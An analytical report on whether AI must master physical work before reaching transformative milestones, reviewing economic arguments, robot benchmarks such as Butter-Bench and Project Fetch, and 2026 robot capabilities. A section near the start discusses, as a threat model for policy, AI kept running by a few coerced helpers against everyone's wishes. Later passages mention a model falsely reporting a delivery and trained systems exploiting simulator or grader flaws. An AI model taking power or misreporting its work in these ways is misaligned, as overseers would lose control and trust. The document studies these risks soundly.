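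The economy could still change a lot. Suppose, for simplicity, that output equals the square root of the product of cognitive and physical work. If AI increases cognitive work a hundredfold and physical work doesn't change, output grows tenfold, since √100 = 10. The people who do the physical work still earn half of the total, which is now ten times larger. Epoch AI's analyst thinks that remote work can substitute for other work fairly easily, in which case physical work would hold back growth even less.

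The economic argument therefore supports requiring physical ability when defining the point at which human labour becomes obsolete. It gives little support for requiring it when defining the point at which AI transforms the economy, because AI could do that while electricians were busier and better paid than ever.

### Counting the people AI still needs

A safety trigger that required a self-sufficient AI population would come too late, and Cotra accepts this. Cotra offers the milestone as a forecasting target. In the Asterisk debate, Cotra calls it a late milestone and expects weaker versions to be more useful for policy.

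A weaker version would count the people AI still needs. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and would like somebody to map the whole production chain, recording what people and machines do at each step. Researchers could then track the number as it fell. If AI needed only a few thousand people, or a few hundred, a small group of willing or coerced helpers might be enough to keep it running against everyone else's wishes. A government could respond when the number fell to ten million, one million and 100,000, long before it reached zero.

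Lee doubts that AI could still depend on people but need only thousands of them. Machines may do 99% of a job and still need somebody nearby for the rest, and the jobs are spread around the world. If a mine in Chile supplies an essential material, somebody has to be at that mine when a machine gets stuck. If robots took over 99% of the work of 30 million people, the remaining 1% would keep 300,000 people busy full-time, and AI would need more if workers couldn't travel quickly between sites.

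The skills of those people matter as well as their number. Specialists who know how to keep a chip factory running have a lot of bargaining power because AI can't easily replace them, while untrained workers who follow instructions through an earpiece have much less. Lee thinks AI could in theory run a whole society by directing human labour a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, but hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

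## The case that the choice hardly matters because robots would soon follow

If AI matched people at physical work only a year after matching them at computer-based work, requiring physical ability would push a forecast back by only a year, which is small given that published forecasts of AGI differ by decades. A year without safeguards could still be harmful, so the argument that the choice hardly matters applies mainly to forecasts.

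Robots could follow quickly in two ways. AI might operate machines that people already know how to build, much as a person controls a robot remotely. Or AI might speed up research that leads to much better robots. People often conflate the two, but an objection to one may not apply to the other.

### From remote work to robots

The clearest argument that AI could operate existing kinds of machine comes from Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, assumes no new technology and no runaway improvement in AI, only systems that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost. The argument has four steps:

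1. AI that can do every remote job must be good at spatial reasoning, real-time control, predicting how objects behave and learning as it goes, because remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation require those skills.
2. A system with those skills can operate machinery if somebody connects it.
3. The machinery is already good enough. People have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have also built underwater structures and performed surgery by remote control.
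4. AI that can do every remote job could therefore do physical work too, once people build enough machines for it.

In support of the third step, Binder points out that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. The machines couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance, at great expense. Having a person control them remotely solved that problem, but it was worth paying for only where a person couldn't go. If AI could operate the machines, companies would have a reason to build general-purpose ones for it.

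Robot hands are still worse than human ones, but Binder thinks simple grippers would be enough for many tasks. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. Factories could also change the work to suit the machine, for example by bolting a drill to a robot's arm so that it doesn't need fingers to hold the drill or pull a trigger.

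Binder's argument fits a self-sustaining industry, which could design its workplaces around robots, better than it fits parity with people in most physical jobs. An amputee who welds with a hook may still have one good hand, and an electrician's robot in an old house would have to deal with cables and wall cavities laid out for human fingers. The successes of remote control don't show that remote machines could do most physical jobs as well as a person on the spot, because even a slow and clumsy machine is worth having where nobody can go in person.

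The argument also depends on the word "every" in its first step. Accountancy and programming need almost no real-time control, and many cognitive-only definitions, such as METR's, require less than the ability to do all remote work. An AI could meet one of these definitions while still being bad at animation, and Binder's reasoning would not apply to it.

Operating a robot from a distance is a remote job. If "every remote job" includes it, the second step is true by definition, but the definition is no longer really cognitive-only. The dates for cognitive and physical work would then converge because the cognitive date had moved later, which is not what people usually mean when they say robots would soon follow.

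### Learning an unfamiliar robot in hours

A reader who commented on Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* offers better support for the second step. People can use an unfamiliar teleoperated robot fairly well after hours rather than years of practice. If AI systems were no better than people at this, the reader argues, the process that produced them should not be called an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. The reader also suspects that teleoperated robots are cheaper and more capable than the rest of the robot industry would suggest, and remembers a video, probably at least ten years old, of one folding sheets and clearing a table. The reader says they are not an expert on the hardware.

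This reply makes much of the usual worry about robot training data look irrelevant, because people don't need a million recordings of a new gripper to learn to use it. But they have already spent decades handling objects, and know without thinking that a full mug is heavier than an empty one and that a wet plate slips. Erdil's version of Moravec's paradox would add a long evolutionary history of perception and movement. If that background is why people learn new robots quickly, as it may be, a system that is brilliant at desk work might not learn them quickly.

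Inference Magazine's own objection is that even perfect software would leave today's robots unable to do many human tasks, because their hands are weak and have little sense of touch. A skilled person controlling the same robot would face the same limits, so comparing people and AI on the same robot with the same controls could help separate software limits from hardware limits.

### Language models at the controls

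Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) at Andon Labs made that comparison in *Butter-Bench*. They chose a wheeled robot with no arms, so that poor grip or balance could not affect the result. The language model could drive, turn, take photographs, read a map and exchange messages with people, and its overall job was to deliver butter. Each of six models attempted six tasks, five times each. Three people then steered the same robot with the same tools through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the building's layout beforehand.

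| Task | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved, and ask where they are | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Wait until the recipient confirms the pick-up | 67% | 20% | 20% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 100% | 40% | 60% |
| Complete the whole delivery | 100% | 40% | 40% |
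| Average | 95% | 40% | 37% |

These were the two best models. Each task had only five attempts, so one lucky run raises a task's score by 20 percentage points, but the gap between the models and the human average is too large to be explained by luck. The human results also show that the robot and its tools were adequate, so the problem was the models' decisions.

Many of those decisions had little to do with fine control. Grok 4 reported that the butter had arrived, then returned to its charger six seconds later. On the route-planning task, models kept choosing points in a straight line towards the target, ignoring walls, until the robot happened to drift round the corner. Sharrock and colleagues attributed Opus 4.1's 60% score on that task to luck. A Gemini model that Google had trained to reason about the physical world averaged only 27%, although it may have been based on a smaller model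 than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

None of the 2025 models could do every remote job, so their failures don't contradict Binder. The failures do show that a model can be very good at text and still worse than a newcomer at driving a simple robot around a building.

Robot arms are harder to control. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, gave twelve models a range of robot bodies, most of them simulated, and several ways to control them. When the models chose each movement of an arm themselves, they completed between 0 and 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. No model got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor.

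A small change to the controls raised the success rate of Claude Mythos Preview, the best model at controlling the arm directly, from 6% to 32% on a set of ten tasks. The team gave the models a cursor that they could move over the picture from the gripper's camera to find out what lay at that point and how far away it was. The 6% figure had therefore understated what the same model could do with decent controls.

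The models were also too slow to keep a legged robot upright in real time, which takes about 83 commands a second. They produced one every two and a half to five seconds. Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while the models worked out each command for the legs, so slowness doesn't explain those failures.

When a person steers a robot dog with a joystick, software in the robot moves the joints to make it walk, so the fairest comparison with human teleoperation lets the model use the same software. With that help, models completed some simple navigation tasks, but every model that tried to take a real robot dog once around the office corridors failed. They missed turnings or lost track of where they were. In a separate test, Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target reflected in a glass door and charged at the door until somebody stopped the robot.

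Two later experiments with robot arms went better. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MotorMind*, tried to have a general-purpose model control a robot as a human teleoperator would. The model proposes a short movement, such as 12 millimetres forward. Ordinary control software carries it out, and the model looks at the result before continuing. Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, used a similar loop to test GPT-6 Astra in more than 2,000 trials. Neither team trained its model for the tasks.

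| Test | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated household tasks (Li and colleagues) | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a small, fast model | 66.7% |
| The same tasks | GPT-6 Sol | 83.3% |
| Similar tasks with altered objects, positions or instructions | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 53.8% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated manipulation benchmark (Zhou and colleagues) | GPT-6 Astra | 76.0% |
| RoboDojo, another manipulation benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | 26.9% |
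| Simulated tasks that need precise alignment and turning | GPT-6 Astra | 11.1% |
| Tasks on real robots | GPT-6 Astra | 40% |

Li and colleagues also report 95% success on a real arm, including trials in which people disturbed the scene. The tasks differ too much to treat these numbers as a trend. The comparison between the two models in the first rows is more informative, because Li and colleagues changed only the model and the success rate rose by almost 17 percentage points. Binder would expect this result if general ability carries over to robots.

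Zhou and colleagues' results count against a simple version of the same idea. GPT-6 Astra usually understood the task and reliably picked up objects and put them down, but it did badly when it had to line things up precisely, turn and move at the same time, or foresee collisions. The model is exceptionally good at mathematics, so mathematical skill does not guarantee that a model can plan a gripper's path.

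GPT-6 Astra is also slow. In Li and colleagues' tests of visual judgment, it took 8.7 seconds to answer each question, while the small Qwen model took about 0.3 seconds. Astra chose the right next action 60% of the time and correctly judged whether a step was complete 82.5% of the time. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because the questions had different numbers of possible answers. Still, a model that can tell when it has failed at least has a chance to try again.

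If models become good at operating robots, the ability could spread quickly. Engineers now usually adapt the software to each type of robot, which is slow. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) describes an alternative in which a language model in the cloud controls any robot with an internet connection. A car or a factory arm might need only a software update that lets the model read its sensors and send it commands. Isola thinks earlier doubts about language models as robot controllers are starting to weaken, but notes that dedicated systems still perform far better and that delays and unreliability remain a problem for dangerous jobs.

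### Writing the robot's software

A model can steer a robot directly or write a program that steers it, and models have improved much faster at writing the programs.

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested how much Claude could help people who were not robotics experts. In August 2025, Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers and engineers into two teams of four, one with Claude and one without. Each team spent a day trying to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with a program of their own, and finally with no person steering. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both completed, the Claude team took about half as long.

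Claude helped most with connecting a computer to the robot and its sensors. The team without it believed some wrong advice online, gave up on the easiest method and needed a hint from the organisers. But that team was quicker at writing a control program and at tracking the robot's position. There were only two teams, and everyone on them used Claude daily at work, so losing it may have slowed the team without it more than it would slow other people.

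Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, repeated most of the programming tasks less than a year later with Claude Opus 4.7 working almost alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first instruction, and approved the model's commands and its move to each new task. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the time fell sharply:

| | Time for the four tasks |
|---|---|
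| Team without Claude | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7, average of three trials | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

Anthropic had made no special effort to improve Claude's robotics, so this gain came from general progress. The gain is some of the best evidence that AI built mainly for computer work becomes more useful with physical machines as a side effect. But the four tasks were mostly software engineering on a laptop connected to a robot. When the program had to bring the ball back, Opus 4.7 got the robot behind the ball but then knocked it around with too little control. People using the controller had managed to nudge the ball back after some practice, and a researcher with more robotics experience has since written a program that fetches it.

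Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* reports a similar pattern in a test where models write software for a drone that must find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs divided the job into five parts and set the pass mark for each at what its own staff had achieved with coding agents. Claude Fable 5 did best of the fifteen models, passing four parts in its best simulated runs and three in its average run. It failed to turn video of the office into an accurate 3D model. On a real drone, it followed a person more closely than the staff's own program did, but it flew into a wall that it had mistaken for a doorway.

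The last missing part can hold back the whole job, so progress may look slow and then suddenly fast. Fable 5's average runs were about as good as the best runs of models from six months earlier, which suggests that it takes roughly six months to go from occasional success to dependable success. That estimate comes from a single slow-moving drone task in one office, and manipulating objects could take much longer.

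### Better robots through faster research

The second version of the argument doesn't require AI to be a good pilot. Second Thoughts claimed that very capable robots would arrive at most a few years after AI that can do most knowledge work. When a reader asked why, the author gave three reasons. Robots are already improving, partly thanks to the methods behind language models. AI that did most knowledge work would speed up the development of robot software and possibly hardware. And investors would spend heavily on robots once the goal looked close. The author admitted that this was all "handwaving".

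The second reason is the hardest to assess because, as Inference Magazine explains, new ways of training robots have to be tested on robots. These tests are slow and expensive, and failures can break things, whereas an AI company can test whether a new automated researcher is better than the last one entirely on computers. Realistic simulation would ease the problem, but according to the magazine, it would probably help more with planning and coarse movements than with fine control of the fingers.

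New hardware needs even more testing. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, supports projects on artificial muscles, replacements for gearboxes, and skin-like materials whose electrical properties change under pressure. A very capable AI system could suggest where to put the sensors in such a skin, but a simulation would be a poor substitute for testing whether the material survives a month of hard use.

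In an invented example, a robot hand takes one month to design and three months to build and test, and engineers need ten versions before it works well, so the project lasts 40 months. If AI makes the design work instant but changes nothing else, the project still lasts 30 months. If simulation is also good enough that engineers need to build only three versions, it lasts nine. Most of the gain comes from avoiding experiments, and faster thinking can replace experiments only if the simulation is accurate. Inference Magazine expects very good AI to reduce the number of rounds of building and testing without eliminating them, which would leave robots behind AI, but perhaps not far behind.

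Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) raises a broader doubt about predictions that AI will produce astonishing technology within a couple of years. These predictions depend on the assumption that technology is held back mainly by a shortage of extremely skilled workers. Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that automated AI research would quickly produce AI systems well beyond today's human experts. It is less sure that a huge number of such systems could build any given machine quickly, because hardly anyone has worked out how hard particular machines are to develop.

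It proposes choosing one technology, specifying the AI systems' abilities and number, and estimating the time and resources they would need. Here, the technology could be a robot that can wire an unfamiliar house, and the workforce could be a million AI engineers who can order parts and direct laboratory staff. Epoch AI could think of only one public study of this general kind, Binder's work on how fast an economy with plenty of robot labour could expand its solar power.

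Its examples of successful technical foresight include Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who argued in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. AI engineers might greatly shorten such a wait, but the example shows that a correct calculation can come long before a working machine.

None of this affects Binder's argument much, because it relies on machines people can already build. Robots would therefore lag far behind AI only if both versions of the case failed. If today's hardware is good enough, slow hardware research doesn't matter, and if AI is bad at controlling that hardware, faster research might still produce robots that are easier to control.

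### Whether AI could get enough practice

Both versions require AI to become good at physical work that it has rarely or never done. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) doubts that automated AI research would achieve this. In Reed's view, AI systems become good at what they practise, and AI companies lack the data to let them practise most things. The internet contains the code that programmers write, but for most other work it contains only descriptions and advice. Training AI on those is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Methods that learn more from each example wouldn't solve this, because they still need examples.

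Reed also argues that simulation would not solve the problem, because a system that cannot compare its simulation with the real world can't verify that it is really improving. Even in programming, software maintainers would reject almost half of the AI-written changes that automatic graders accept. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. A robot trained only in a simulated kitchen might likewise learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes.

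Reed also argues that nobody can simulate what customers or voters will want, because their preferences become known only when they act. That is a serious problem for an AI system trying to run a company, but it matters less for robots. Whether a pipe leaks, for example, doesn't depend on anybody's preferences, and a robot can check the joint itself.

The research group Forethought has the most detailed answer to objections of this kind. It imagines a software intelligence explosion, in which automated AI researchers make faster and faster progress with roughly the same stock of chips. They would look for a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does. Forethought argues that learning methods transfer well to new tasks, though it accepts that trained AI systems transfer badly. The AlphaZero method can learn either chess or Go, even though a network trained on chess can't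 play Go. The transformer, a design that researchers developed for text, also works for images, sound and robot control.

Researchers could test for this during the explosion. They would develop learning methods on some computer tasks, try them on very different ones and on a few physical tasks, and keep the methods that transferred best. The physical tasks would also answer part of Reed's complaint, since they would give the AI systems some contact with the real world.

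Forethought then estimates how long it would take to collect the remaining data. If 1,000 people in a job wore cameras and recorded their screens for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn most work within a year of the explosion. It expects some delays, because companies may refuse to share their data and some roles are so specialised that AI would have to shadow the one person who does them. It also thinks that data shortages might significantly delay automated AI research, which would postpone the explosion.

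Reed and Forethought both think AI needs experience of real work, and Reed even mentions that an AI company could build factories and pay workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. Reed expects this to be slow and very expensive, while Forethought expects it to take months. Much of this disagreement is about how many examples the new learning method would need. 300 years of experience would be plenty for a method that learns as efficiently as a person, but if it needs a thousand times as much, the same plan would require a million people in every job.

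Video also leaves out part of a physical job. It shows where a plumber's hands go but not how hard they grip, and a robot with different hands would have to learn what its own fingers can do. That takes practice with real robots. A thousand of them working for four months could supply another 300 years of experience. Getting that experience doesn't sound like a serious obstacle for a rich company with a very efficient learning method, but it could be a very serious one if the method were as inefficient as today's.

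### What would refute each version

Binder's argument depends on the second step, that a system with the skills for every remote job can operate machinery. The best test would be a harder Butter-Bench with capable arms. People and AI systems would use the same robot, controls and low-level software, with the same few hours of practice, on jobs such as replacing a light switch. If neither could do the work, the problem would be the machine, and the third step would be wrong for that kind of job. If people succeeded and AI failed, the result would count against the second step, provided the AI could already do nearly all other remote work, including animation and mechanical design. A few months of failure might only mean that the models were too slow or the controls didn't suit them. If the failures continued for several years despite faster models and better controls, the claim that skill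 at remote work brings skill with machines would be hard to defend.

No current model meets the condition about other remote work, so the tests so far can't show whether robots would soon follow. They do make an immediate transition look unlikely, because the best models are already exceptional at some computer work but still unreliable with a robotic gripper.

The version that relies on better robots depends on the assumption that faster AI research also speeds up robotics, despite the need for physical experiments. If METR is right that the pace of AI research at Anthropic has roughly doubled, forecasters can start checking this now. The assumption would be wrong if AI research stayed at double speed or more for several years and robots got no better at unfamiliar tasks than their earlier trend predicted.

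## What robots can do in 2026 and what holds them back

Robots work reliably without human control in places that a company can arrange around them, such as warehouses. They still fail often in homes and at jobs with many different steps. The best robots run on models trained specifically to produce movements, which control robots much better than general-purpose models do. In Anthropic's tests, general-purpose models handled objects far more successfully when they could call on a specialised movement model than when they steered the robot arm themselves. The specialised model usually did slightly better still without supervision, although the strongest general-purpose models helped with tasks it couldn't manage alone.

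### How a robot model works

Most of these specialised systems are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Developers usually build and use one as follows:

1. They start with a model that has already learned from images and text on the internet. It can recognise a towel and connect it with the word "fold", but it can't move anything.
2. They train it on demonstrations. A person usually steers the robot through a task by teleoperation while a computer records the images, the instruction and the movements. The model learns to predict the operator's next movements from what the cameras show.
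3. In use, the model makes the same kind of prediction from live images. The robot carries out a short series of movements, the cameras show where the towel has ended up, and the model predicts again.

The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes a typical design. Physical Intelligence, a US start-up that makes models for many kinds of robot, built its π0.7 model on Google's Gemma 3, which has four billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It added a part with 860 million parameters that generates the robot's movements.

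A robot can take a while to work out what is in a room, but it has to react at once if it is about to drop a glass. *Helix*, from the Californian humanoid robot maker Figure, describes a model with two parts. The slower part interprets the scene and the instruction, and the faster part issues movement commands 200 times a second. Each command has to be ready in five thousandths of a second, far less time than a general-purpose model such as GPT-6 Astra takes to respond. Many humanoids also use a separate planning model. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) describes this model as writing a high-level plan for the movement model to carry out.

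Physical Intelligence tested what each kind of training data contributes by training an earlier model, π0.5, without some of it. Without internet images and text, the robot followed instructions just as often in familiar cases (86%), but its rate in unfamiliar cases fell from 94% to 80%. When the company instead left out recordings from stationary robots in many other homes, the rate in unfamiliar cases fell to 33%. Internet data helps a robot handle new things, but varied physical experience helped much more in this test.

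### Why training data is scarce

Varied physical experience is expensive to collect. Rodney Brooks, who has worked in robotics for fifty years, points out in *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* that the text and video used to train chatbots already existed, while robot companies have to pay people to perform manual tasks and record them doing it. He adds that universities can no longer afford this.

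Teaching a robot a single skill can take thousands of demonstrations. Google DeepMind used 2,000 to teach a robot to lace a shoe from an easy starting position, and the robot succeeded 70% of the time. From a messier starting position, it succeeded only 40% of the time after 3,000 demonstrations. If each demonstration took two minutes, including putting the shoe back, the harder version would have taken an operator 100 hours.

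Data from one robot also works poorly for training another, because arms differ in length, weight and grip. Some recordings show clumsy or slow attempts that developers don't want a model to copy. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes how the company made more of its data usable by labelling recordings with their speed, quality and type of control, so the model could learn from poor attempts without copying them. Some training examples also include a picture of how the scene should look at the end of the current step.

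Figure instead pays people to film themselves doing chores. More than 90,000 people contribute each week, according to *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026). Together they add roughly 50,000 hours of recordings a day. By comparison, π0.5 learned from about 400 hours of recordings of the type of mobile robot that Physical Intelligence used in its tests.

The two numbers measure different things, because a video of someone folding a towel contains no commands for a robot's motors. Figure still has to collect demonstrations for each chore, though Fox reports that its newest model needed only half as many as a comparable earlier one.

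### What robots could do in February 2026

In *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) rated robots on 14 specific tasks using a five-stage scale. They counted only robots that act without human control, which excludes most industrial robots because those follow a script or a remote operator. For each task, they considered whichever robot did it best, humanoid or not.

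| Stage | What it means | Tasks at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Robots have shown individual skills, with severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash, watering plants |
| Validated in the lab | Robots have shown most of the required skills fairly reliably in controlled settings | Sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
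| Pilot deployment | Robots do the work for real, in limited places or conditions | Delivering food, carrying a person through a building |
| Production deployment | Robots do the work commercially and have proved their value | Picking warehouse items, inspecting things underwater |

Among manipulation tasks, robots are most advanced at warehouse picking. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed, and alerts a person when it can't pick one. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such warehouse robots succeed more than 99% of the time, and perhaps 99.9%. Over 10,000 picks, raising the success rate from 99% to 99.9% would reduce calls for help from 100 to ten.

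For package sorting, the best evidence was an unedited one-hour video of a Figure humanoid turning parcels so that a scanner could read them. The robot was right about 95% of the time but was about four times slower than an average employee, and Figure didn't test it on other kinds of packages.

Laundry robots had been used more outside the lab. DYNA Robotics' machines folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% met the required quality. Clothes are harder to fold than towels. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success with T-shirts and shorts but 75% with items such as jeans, although one of its robots folded 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home.

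No robot had attempted the whole cable task, which ends with a working computer. In one experiment, a robot inserted four types of rigid connector with 100% success, taking 27 seconds for each connector. The Chinese battery maker CATL claims that humanoid robots can plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. The robots in both examples could reach the sockets easily, but a robot connecting cables in a PC would have to reach into a cramped case.

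Robots had barely begun to assemble furniture. In the closest attempt, a robot at Berkeley held planks in place while a person drove in all the screws. The robot handled only one type of plank, and the last plank had special handles to make it easier to grip.

Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people at the tasks in the study. Rivière and Denain don't consider speed the main obstacle, partly because a robot can work 20 hours a day. But even at 20 hours a day, a robot matches a person's eight-hour shift only if it is at most 2.5 times slower. A robot four times slower would do five hours' worth of human work in a day, and one ten times slower would do two. Speed matters less in a home, where a robot can fold the towels while everyone is out.

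The main bottleneck is transferring skills to new objects and settings. A robot that can open only one particular lock is of little use to somebody with a different lock. Poor transfer is tolerable in a warehouse, where managers can keep the shelves, lighting and containers the same, but it is a bigger problem in homes and on building sites, which change all the time.

Poor transfer is also less of a problem for some of the heavy work a self-sustaining industry would need. Caterpillar and Komatsu have deployed thousands of self-driving trucks in remote mines, where they run continuously with little supervision. Rivière and Denain also describe a view that few manufacturing jobs still depend mainly on skilled hands, because companies have already automated the repetitive tasks with simple machines. Even so, an industry without people would need robots to build new sites and deal with unexpected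 breakdowns, and transfer matters most for that kind of work.

### Newer systems and what they transfer

Companies have released better models since February, and several results involve transfer. Every result in this table comes from the company that made the model.

| Model | Result | Type of evidence | What the model transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence π0.7 (April) | Folded T-shirts with two large industrial arms | Experiment with a human comparison | A familiar task to a different robot |
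| Physical Intelligence π0.7 | Put a sweet potato into an air fryer, with coaching | Demonstration | Familiar skills to a new appliance |
| Gemini Robotics 2 (July) | Tied knots, sealed a bag and put a watering can on a low shelf | Demonstration | Little shown, though one model controlled several types of hand |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 (July) | Learned to use new two-armed robots, typically from fewer than 200 examples | Company benchmark | Earlier training to a different robot, after some practice |
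| Figure Helix 2.5 (September) | Completed 237 of 420 chores in 30 unfamiliar homes | Trials with published failures | Familiar chores to new homes and objects |

The T-shirt experiment is the most informative of these for separating the limits of a robot's software from those of its hardware. Physical Intelligence had no recordings of the industrial arms folding laundry, and the arms are heavier and less precise than the small robot that supplied the folding data. It asked the expert operators who had made the original recordings to fold shirts with the industrial arms for the first time. The operators had an average of 375 hours of remote-control experience, and the model succeeded as often as they did. In Butter-Bench, by contrast, models did far worse than people controlling the same, much simpler robot. Shirt folding is one of the tasks that robot companies practise most, so the T-shirt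 result may not hold for rewiring a house.

The air fryer test shows π0.7's limits more clearly. When told only to load a sweet potato, the robot made several false starts and didn't finish. It did much better when a person told it each step. After several rounds of this coaching, Physical Intelligence trained a planning model on the instructions, and the robot could then do the job without a coach. The air fryer was almost entirely new to the model. Researchers searched the training data and found two recordings of a robot closing one, plus some loosely related material from another robot.

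Google DeepMind's models now control a whole humanoid, including its legs. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a robot that walks to a table, picks up a watering can and puts it in a bin on a bottom shelf. Parada says the robots still need to move faster and the company is still working towards human-level dexterity. The films show that the robot has done each task, but not how often it would succeed. Google DeepMind used the same trained model for two different humanoid hands and for a pair of arms with simple grippers, according to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. There is better evidence of learning for the smaller on-device model. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that, on robots absent from its original training, this model learned faster than its predecessor and reached a significantly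 higher success rate.

Figure's test of Helix 2.5 is the most useful for judging home robots, because the company published its failures. Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its Figure 03 humanoid tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. According to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute that followed, each chore had 140 trials. The robot succeeded in 67% of trials with beds, 62% with towels and 40% with toys, or 56% overall. An otherwise identical model trained without recordings of people succeeded in only about 9%.

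Figure called this "zero-shot" performance because the homes and objects were new to the robot, but it had trained the robot on all three chores elsewhere. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that an AI model and human reviewers checked that the test objects had not appeared in the training data for the chores. According to the Chinese report on the dispute, the homes still looked like 30 well-lit showrooms.

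A trial counted as a success only if the robot put away every one of 13 to 15 toys, or folded all four towels and placed them in a basket, without a person having to step in for safety. If each item had the same independent chance of success, a 62% rate for four towels would mean about 89% for each towel (0.89^4 ≈ 0.63), and a 40% rate for 14 toys would mean roughly 94% for each toy. The robot is therefore much better at single actions than at the whole chores that owners want done.

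Tony Zhao, who runs the rival company Sunday Robotics, argued that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation, and Figure's robot failed almost half the time. Sunday's own robot folded 778 of 785 garments (99.1%), one at a time. At that rate, it would still fold four in a row successfully about 96% of the time. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid robots at another company, went further, saying Figure's numbers prove that learning by imitation doesn't generalise, because a system that generalises should work every time in a new place.

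Ensslen's standard seems too strict. A rise from 9% to 56% in homes the robot had never entered is transfer, though far from reliable. Zhao's criticism is harder to answer, especially for a robot that might be in the same room as a toddler.

Figure thinks more data will close the gap. It trained models on one, two, four and eight times as many recordings of people, and their errors in predicting the robot's next movement fell steadily as the data increased. Figure used the three smaller models to predict the largest one's error very accurately. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, asks whether the robot could reach 95% success within a few months. We can't tell from the trend, because it tracks prediction errors, and nobody knows whether or how much a given improvement would reduce failures such as losing grip on a pillow.

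Robots look less capable in public tests than in company films. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index found robots fail about 88% of household tasks. The World Humanoid Robot Games were held before an audience in 2026, which makes it harder for a company to show only its best attempt. Steve Newman watched a handful of videos from the games and, in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (2026), described impressive feats along with "a lot of spectacular failures". Newman writes for Second Thoughts, the blog that published the forecast of very capable robots at most a few years after AI that does most knowledge work.

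### Hands and touch

The first obstacle Newman lists is matching the human hand, which can bend in roughly two dozen ways and has about 17,000 touch sensors. Some robot hands equal or exceed that flexibility. The most flexible have 27 independent movements, and the hand that tied knots for Google DeepMind has 22. But none combines human flexibility with human sensitivity, strength and durability. Companies have fitted thousands of tiny sensors into a robotic fingertip, for example, but the sensors don't survive heavy use.

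A better hand is also harder to control. A two-fingered gripper can only open, close and turn, while a hand with 22 joints can hold a screwdriver in many ways, most of them useless for driving a screw. Soft materials add to the difficulty because they may sag or slip while the robot moves them.

Brooks is especially sceptical about touch, and titled a later essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. People rely on touch for fine work, but the training data mostly leaves it out. Brooks notes that companies collect films of people's movements and data from gloves that record finger positions but only sometimes forces. Films don't show how hard somebody is pressing, so a model trained on them would have to learn the right pressure some other way, and more of them might not help.

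The best reply is that robots have already done precise work without a sense of touch. The roboticist who devised a set of challenges called the Robot Olympics expected tasks such as turning a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensors. Physical Intelligence did them with cameras and simple grippers, after an operator had demonstrated each task many times. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist admits he "wildly underestimated what’s possible with vision-only and simple manipulators".

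This shows that some delicate jobs don't require touch. A camera can sometimes reveal force indirectly, for instance when a knife bends or the bread moves. But the robot took about five times as long as a person to use the key, and Physical Intelligence's average success rate across the Olympic tasks was about 52%. Rivière and Denain suspect that the company trained the robot on those particular locks, because the robot turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole. It had learned a precise movement but might not be able to open an unfamiliar, stiff lock.

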